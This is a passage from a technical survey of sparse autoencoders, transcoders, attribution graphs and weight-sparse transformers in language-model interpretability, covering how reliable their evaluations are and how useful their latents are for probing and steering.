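| Design | Similarity at L0 of 20 | Similarity at L0 of 100 | Explained variance at L0 of 100 |
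|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 94.7% |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 88.9% |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 89.1% |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 84.0% |

Every design did better with an L0 of 100, far above the true value, than with 20, which is below it. This fits the finding in *Sparse but Wrong* that too few active latents do more harm than too many.

The two teams' results conflict on Matryoshka autoencoders, which came last here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best, despite poor reconstructions, in a comparison with BatchTopK, JumpReLU, L1 and one other design. That comparison did not include plain TopK, and the teams used different training settings and different measures of similarity. Until someone runs both sets of settings with one measure, the evidence that Matryoshka training produces latents closer to the true features is mixed.

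Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested an autoencoder that uses matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time, much as K-SVD does. This should avoid some mistakes of a one-step encoder. The autoencoder's reconstructions improved, but it achieved this by exploiting chance overlaps between features, and it learned the true features less well. This result gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' caution about stronger solvers.

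Theory also suggests that recovery is difficult. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived an exact solution for what a sparse autoencoder learns under their assumptions. The autoencoder generally fails to recover the true features fully unless they are extremely sparse. They propose reweighting the reconstruction error so that it depends more on the underlying features and less on the mixed activations, and report that this makes the latents clearer.

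### Partly random autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions whose training was restricted. One version kept its random decoder directions fixed, and another kept its random encoder weights fixed. A third, called soft-frozen, could change its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

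The table gives results for BatchTopK with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing test measures how well a single latent classifies texts, for example by topic or language. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test swaps latent values between two words. A successful edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language Parisians speak as French.

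| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The researchers also had a language model describe 200 latents from each version and use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each latent. They summarise the scores as 0.87 for the partly random baselines and 0.90 for trained autoencoders; guessing would score 0.50. The soft-frozen version of BatchTopK scored 0.88.

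The soft-frozen version can learn more than the word "random" suggests. If a true feature is perpendicular to the random start, a direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts feature satisfies the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 leaves at most 0.31 parts for learning. Under that limit, the scores fell to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, so dictionaries that have learned little about direction can still score fairly well on these tests.

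The interpretability score is less surprising because it depends on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and the soft-frozen version's encoder could learn freely. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Learning therefore strongly affected whether the latents had a describable pattern of activity, but it had much less effect on the results of the other two tests.

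The editing test was particularly uninformative on a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and on a layer of Llama 3 8B, where every version, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder, and automated methods still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. A transformer with random weights still receives different words as different vectors, so its activations contain information about the text, and an autoencoder trained on them can find latents for particular words. Bricken and colleagues had seen such single-word latents in their shuffled transformer.

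Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this test with GPT-2 and also checked stability. Latents from the untrained network could again have high interpretability scores, but few of them reappeared from one run to the next. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one when interpretability scores did not. A researcher with time for only one extra check could reasonably train a second autoencoder and discard the latents that do not recur.

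### Faults in the tests

Equal scores for trained and partly random autoencoders might mean that training finds nothing real, or that the tests cannot detect what it finds. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives reasons to think the tests are at fault. Chanin ran the standard set of tests, SAEBench, five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the tests' random seed. For probing with one latent, differences of less than about 0.035 between two autoencoders could be noise, and the gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder and their fully random decoder was about 0.03.

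Two other tests were worse. They measure whether switching off a group of latents removes one concept while leaving others intact. With groups of 500 latents, their scores fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, so an untrained autoencoder would appear better than a trained one. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Small improvements in a design could therefore easily go unnoticed, and chance could put a slightly worse design ahead.

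Averaging over latents can also hide problems. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the latents contributing most to the codes were less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active of thousands of latents supplied 7.8% of the total activity on an input. Sparser autoencoders relied more on a few dominant latents. A low L0 may therefore come partly from dropping weak latents, while the strong ones still mix several meanings.

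TopK's near-perfect score on artificial data also supports the method, since it shows that an autoencoder can find true features when they exist and are equally common. But the advantage did not carry over to the language model Gemma 2 2B, where partly random versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one, as they did for the other designs.

A more modest defence of sparse autoencoders is that their latents can usefully describe a network's activations even if they are not the network's own features. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, two different dictionaries for the same network can both be useful.

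This defence still requires the codes to preserve the information that the model needs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced a model's activations with reconstructions and used the result to calculate an upper bound on the original model's prediction error. For GPT-2 small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, the bound was lower than the error of a predictor that gives every token the same probability. This is a weak test, and they left open whether individual latents mean anything. The true and merged codes for "short" would pass it equally well, because their reconstructions are identical.

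Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice to analyze latents, neurons or larger groups as a hypothesis to test. They also distinguish between information a researcher can read from a network and information the network uses. To show that a network uses a latent labeled as representing a city, a researcher must change the latent and find that the network's later calculations change as the label predicts.

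### Counting bits instead of active latents

L0 does not account for the size of the dictionary. In 2024, Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed judging autoencoders instead by description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the activations. This total includes the bits that specify which latents are active and the bits that record their strengths.

Suppose each active latent's strength takes 8 bits to record. Picking one entry from a dictionary of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so a code with ten active latents takes 10 × (12 + 8) = 200 bits. Picking one from a dictionary of 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, so a code with eight active latents takes 8 × (20 + 8) = 224 bits. The larger dictionary gives a lower L0 but a longer description. Minimising description length therefore discourages adding an entry for every combination, such as "Einstein", unless the combination is common enough that the entry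 saves more bits than it adds. Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself would favour small dictionaries further.

Absorption is harder to remove this way. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the parent was active in 25% of examples and the child in 5%, always with the parent. If the two latents are encoded independently, recording which are active takes at least 1.10 bits per example on average for the true features and 1.01 bits for the merged version, so absorption still gives the shorter description. If the encoding uses the fact that the child implies the parent, both versions take 0.99 bits. Minimizing description length then no longer favors absorption, but it doesn't favor the true features either. Both versions describe the same activations, so deciding between them takes an experiment on the network, like the one in which removing the S component from the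 "short" latent removed most of its effect on spelling.

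## Sparse connections between features and between neurons, 2023 to 2026

Even if every latent matched one of a network's own features, a list of the active latents would not show how the network gets from a prompt to an answer. A latent at one layer affects latents at later layers partly through the MLP between them, which may have thousands of neurons. Autoencoders make the codes before and after the MLP sparse, but not the connections between them, so nearly every latent before the MLP may affect nearly every latent after it.

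The neurons' nonlinear functions also make these effects vary from text to text. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1), where *u* and *v* are the values of two latents. Raising *u* from 0 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1 when *v* is 1, but has no effect when *v* is 0. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a case where an experiment on one text shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates a latent after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

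Descriptions of latents do not fill this gap. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that a label based on when a latent is active does not specify what would change if the latent were off. A latent might, for example, only influence which earlier words the next layer attends to. They read some effects from the weights by comparing a latent's decoder direction with the directions that make the model output each token. In 88% to 100% of comparisons at each layer, switching off a latent that pointed to a coherent group of tokens changed the expected token's score more than switching off a matched latent did. This confirms that such latents affect the output but does not show the steps in between.

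Researchers have therefore tried to make the computation sparse as well. Some leave the network as it is and search for a small set of latents and connections behind one behaviour. Others train a network whose weights are mostly zero, so that it has few connections.

### Circuits made of latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the latents that decide whether Pythia-70M continues a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. They then used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the model's preference as

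*m* = log P("are") − log P("is")

The indirect effect of a latent is the change in *m* when the model runs on one prompt but the latent takes its value from the other. Measuring this separately for every latent would take too long, so the researchers estimated it:

indirect effect ≈ (slope of *m* with respect to the latent) × (change in the latent's value)

If the slope is 0.5 and the latent goes from 0 to 3, the estimate is 1.5. Because the slope can vary, they averaged it over ten points between the two values. They kept the latents with the largest effects and chose the connections between them in a similar way. The circuit could also include error nodes, which hold whatever an autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

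To test a circuit, they froze everything outside it at its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (*m* for the circuit − *m* with everything frozen) / (*m* for the whole model − *m* with everything frozen)

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison favours the latents, because a single error node can carry much uninterpreted information. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged the circuits.

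For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers labelled a circuit by hand. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the relative clause and help carry that information past it, and others promote the matching verb form. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained. This smaller circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

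### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder removes the dense step between latents. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the input. With *x* as the MLP's input, training minimises

‖MLP(*x*) − (*Dz* + *b*)‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ, where *z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *c*)

The trained transcoder can then stand in for the MLP. Leaving aside routes through attention, an earlier latent *i* contributes the following amount to the input of a later latent *j*:

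*z*ᵢ × (*d*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the earlier latent's decoder direction and *w*ⱼ is the later latent's vector of encoder weights. Their dot product is the same for any text. If it is 0.6, an earlier latent with a value of 2 adds 1.2 to the later one's input. Dunefsky and colleagues could also interpret some latents without any text, by multiplying the encoder weights by each token's vector. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to Polish surnames.

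The transcoder's latents were no harder to interpret than the autoencoder's. The researchers shuffled together 50 latents from each and, without knowing which model a latent came from, judged it by the examples that activated it most strongly. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the autoencoder's. Sixteen of those 38 seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the 41.

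Fixed weights between latents can still mislead. Because the directions in an overcomplete dictionary overlap, two latents that are never active together can have a large weight between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call these interference weights. Many of the strongest connections they found for a latent that promotes the names of games led to unrelated latents. Accounting for how often two latents were active together removed many of the irrelevant connections, but it can also hide real ones, since a latent that reliably keeps another off will never be active alongside it.

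### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active on each token.

"Circuit Tracing" (2025) first replaces every MLP in a model at once. In an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million latents predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, but a replacement that disagrees half the time cannot be relied on to explain a particular answer. The paper therefore builds a separate replacement for each prompt, with error nodes that make up the difference from the original. It also fixes the attention patterns, which determine how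 much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original model. The error nodes guarantee that the output matches exactly, so the match is no evidence that the replacement works in the same way as the original.

With attention fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions as connections from the prompt to the answer. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the contributions entering each node and rescale them to add up to 1. If one latent supplies 0.5 of a second latent's input, and the second supplies 0.4 of the output's, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80%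 of the total influence, then the connections responsible for about 98% of what remains.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of connections by a factor of 500. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The table shows how different thresholds affect the graph for one prompt, which asked for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

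| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter measure counts only influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. Before pruning, graphs from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model averaged 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 on the stricter measure. The other 39% of the influence began at error nodes, which can't be traced back any further.

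The researchers then grouped related latents by hand, because individual latents were often too specific. They found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve, so anyone who wants a single "say 'during'" step in the graph has to build it from several latents.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

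The attribution graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the longer route, latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas", while latents for "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups then activate latents that promote "Austin". The shorter route goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" latents weakened the "Texas" latents but barely affected those that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-promoting latents made it give answers that were not capitals. The researchers also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the "California" latents. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered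 "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because someone who knew only that "Dallas" leads to "Austin" would not have expected that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and even in those, they say, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

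Fixing the attention patterns causes some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to latents active after the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model picked 1945, because the model made that choice through attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

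The graph can also have the wrong steps. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to many later layers, so one latent can sometimes replace a chain of two or three, which lowers the sparsity penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder represented a multi-step calculation as a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. Like absorption, this gives a shorter but less accurate description of the network. In the graphs from the 18-layer model, paths from prompt to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues consider the shorter paths an advantage for the reader, but acknowledge that some may leave out steps the model takes.

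Changing latents in the replacement model and making the same changes in the original model produced effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more useful for suggesting experiments than for settling how the model works.

A transcoder may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons can describe a computation as sparsely as autoencoder latents, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. This seems to conflict with the count of 1,500 neurons in the verb experiment. But Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an activation as a neuron, including those of the residual stream, which may explain part of the difference.

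### Training with mostly zero weights

In their 2025 work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues returned to the lasso's kind of sparsity, in which few weights are nonzero. The lasso's inputs have names, but in a transformer only the tokens at either end do, so researchers have to work out what the neurons in between respond to.

The training method resembles hard selection more than the lasso. After each update, it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix, without shrinking them, and sets the rest to zero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The network starts dense, and the number of nonzero weights usually falls steadily over the first half of training. The researchers also limited activations, typically allowing one in four to be nonzero.

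They trained the networks on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and switching it off freezes it at its average value over the training data. They then used an optimiser to search for the fewest nodes that kept the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

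The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. A model maintained its performance on a task when everything outside the task's circuit was frozen, but did far worse when only the circuit was frozen.

Part of the sixteenfold difference comes from how the researchers counted connections. If ten neurons in a dense network each read from ten channels, they have 100 connections, even if some are weak. If each neuron reads from only two channels, they have 20. The count can therefore fall even if the circuit has just as many neurons and their meanings are no clearer.

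### How one network closes a string

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for matching the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and nine connections.

Near the start of the network, two MLP neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates the type. A later attention head uses both. In attention, a token compares its query with the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of those that match. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The last token's query is always positive, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The network then closes the quotation with a double mark if the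 head's output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and explaining each one in this way took about a day.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The complete network made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found the weak points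 of their apartment formula in the same way, by reading it. A successful prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label for a neuron.

### The price of zeros

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Making a network sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it without adding nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

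In return, the approach guarantees that the connections are few. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a big advantage is that it rules out interference weights. But even among the weights with the largest effects in sparse networks, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a reliable short description for only about a quarter.

The circuits may also misrepresent the network. Pruning looks for any small set of nodes that can do the task while the rest are fixed at their average values, and that set might do the task differently from the full network. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results and presents evidence that this happens. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, in which the unused nodes take varied values from real text.

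To apply the idea to existing models, they trained a sparse network alongside a dense one and learned to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

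Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a new network. They approximate a weight matrix *W* of an existing model as

*W* ≈ *AB*, with most entries of *A* and *B* equal to zero

Each column of *A*, with the matching row of *B*, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. At equal accuracy, the resulting circuits generally had fewer connections than those from transcoders, and fitting the factors took less than 1% as much data. They tested models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix at a time in that model. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 small, and had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors added up.

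*Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead makes the MLP activations sparse during training and leaves the weights dense. Its main model allows only eight active neurons in each MLP and also has compact, readable circuits. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interpretability is still hard to preserve in networks with sparse weights beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

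## Whether people can read and use sparse features, 2023 to 2026

Anyone can type a sentence into Neuronpedia and see which latents it activates, each with a short label that a language model wrote. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind remarked in 2025 that the active latents often have no crisp explanation. A label can be wrong because the latent also responds to other things or doesn't respond to everything the label describes. Even an accurate label may not help someone who wants to catch harmful requests or change how a model writes, so the usefulness of latents is a separate question from the accuracy of their labels.

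### Judging latents without labels

In 2023 studies, researchers rated latents by hand or had one language model write labels and another use them to predict the latents' activity. The automated method can give a low score because the latent is meaningless or only because its label is bad. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose avoided this ambiguity by adapting the word-intrusion test. The reader sees five short passages with some tokens highlighted and tries to pick the one that does not activate the latent at all. The other four activate it about equally strongly.

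Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Both are specialists, so a layperson might do worse.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, its scores for the latents had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. Two methods that rely on written labels correlated less with the human scores. Fuzzing, in which a language model reads the label and judges whether a highlighted token activates the latent, had a correlation of 0.69. Detection, in which the model judges whether anything in a passage activates the latent, had a correlation of 0.50. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since Claude took the same test as the people, but bad labels would also produce it.

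The human score rose to its highest, 78%, when the passages came from the top tenth of a latent's activity. Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activated the latent and the odd one out differed only in how strongly it did so. If a latent only marked whether one thing was present, nobody could tell these passages apart. But when four came from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. A label based on the strongest examples may therefore describe the weak ones badly.

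Smith and colleagues suggest weighting each latent's score by how often it is active, so that the average doesn't hide unreadable latents that are active all the time.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested whether people can use written labels for latents. Three annotators each read labels for 50 latents. For each latent, they saw two texts with similar meanings, one that strongly activated it and one that did not activate it, and chose the one they thought activated it. With labels from the paper's own method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 latents (87%), compared with 25 expected from guessing. This is good evidence that some labels help people predict a latent's behaviour, but the test covered only strong activations.

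A harder test replaces every latent's true activity with the activity a reader predicts from the labels, then checks whether the language model still works. Paulo and Belrose tried this in other work and report mostly negative results. Readers can be right about most latents one at a time and still make too many errors to reproduce the full set of activities.

### What a good label can miss

A latent labelled "harmful requests" may miss some harmful requests, and a list of texts that activate it can't show this. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a latent activates on new texts of the same kind. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated the latent, without any label, and asked it for ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

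They applied the method to the million-entry dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, high enough that a reader would trust their labels, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

The new passages themselves could have caused the failures, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The latents were therefore failing to activate on texts that people considered the same as the real examples.

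About 6% of the well-labelled latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but the true share may well be higher. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and kept 2,061, dropping those that activated too rarely or that stopped responding when their own examples were shortened. They acknowledge that this filtering may favour simpler latents. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.

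A latent can detect a concept in one language and largely miss it in another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a latent in Gemma 2 9B labeled "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase for "living room" at all. The label would have been correct with "in English" added.

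*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) is named after an example of the opposite error. A reader who sees that a coffee latent is active would expect text about coffee, but the latent also activates on coffins, presumably because the words begin with the same letters. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet results with an open model, Llama 3.1. They could extract latents and use them to change what the model wrote, but the changes depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

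Labels also tend to be too broad, as Gao and colleagues found with "don't stop". In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) informally checked some labels by having language models turn them into search patterns, then comparing the matches with the latents' activity. About half the labels were almost exactly right, and the rest covered more than the latent did, to varying degrees.

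### People working with latents

Experiments in which people use latents to predict or repair a model seem to be rare. The annotators in the *SAEExplainer* study predicted what a latent would do, which is easier than predicting what the language model would do. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) tested whether people could predict a model's output, but it used image classifiers and no sparse autoencoders. The classifier's last layer was sparse, so each class depended on few features. Crowdworkers saw five of the features for a class, with their coefficients, and guessed the model's predictions correctly 63% of the time.

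Researchers have used latents directly to repair models. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues, who used circuits of latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues found few such successes, and each concerned a single example. None of these studies compared people who had latents with people who did not, whereas the apartment-price experiments made that comparison for the coefficients of a formula. Most evidence about whether latents are useful compares them with other technical methods on the same task.

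### Classifiers built on latents

Kantamneni and colleagues tested latents in probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations. They reasoned that if each latent stands for a concept, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled by chance patterns.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they took Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. The standard methods, including logistic regression, used this activation directly. To test sparse features, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them with the lasso's L1 penalty.

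If researchers try many methods and report the best test score, an extra method can look useful by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each task on separate validation data, with and without the latents among the options, and then measured its performance on the test data. Latents scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score.

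The researchers also tested harder conditions, where they had expected latents to help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and gave up to half the examples the wrong label. Latents brought no improvement on average. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, latents often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. Less sparse dictionaries, which had more active latents, gave better classifiers.

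One encouraging result shrank when the researchers strengthened the standard methods they were comparing latents with. Latents at the last token beat those methods on 2.2% of tasks, and taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%. But the standard methods were still reading only the last token. Once they too could use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that latents repeatedly looked promising until compared with a strong enough method.

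These results do not show that the latents misrepresent the network, because logistic regression on activations already works well, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true concepts might improve on it only slightly. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that latents separate concepts better than a model's own neurons and make it possible to suppress a concept more precisely. Neurons are the right comparison for someone choosing what to inspect, but an engineer who wants a classifier can train a probe instead.

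### Detecting and steering on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two tasks. In concept detection, the task is to determine whether a text contains a concept. In steering, the task is to make a model write about the concept. To steer with a latent, researchers add a multiple of its decoder direction to the model's activations as the model writes.

The study used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts were taken from the latents' labels, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote texts containing each concept and, for the test, some deliberately difficult texts that used related words in a different sense. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept.

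For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence if the text no longer makes sense.

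| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

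The two bottom rows separate the quality of the labels from the quality of the latents. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best detected each concept in the training examples, instead of relying on the labels, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but choosing by label selected a different latent. However, simple word counts did about as well as the better latent, and steering did not improve. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

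In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents with the tags that users attach to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They gave a latent a tag, such as "baseball", if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several of the site's forums, these latents scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but below prompting.

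This is a partial rebuttal, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge. AxBench sampled latents broadly, while they selected the ones that best matched common tags. Prompting also improved with their simpler labels. They showed that some latents steer well and that people can find them, which is useful for checking what a latent does. They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for products.

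The linear probe's scores show that a good detector can be a poor means of control, and that this isn't peculiar to latents. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines why. Texts show how a latent's activity varies with the model's answers. An intervention changes the latent alone, which may push the activations in a direction that ordinary texts never do, so the texts can't show what the intervention will do.

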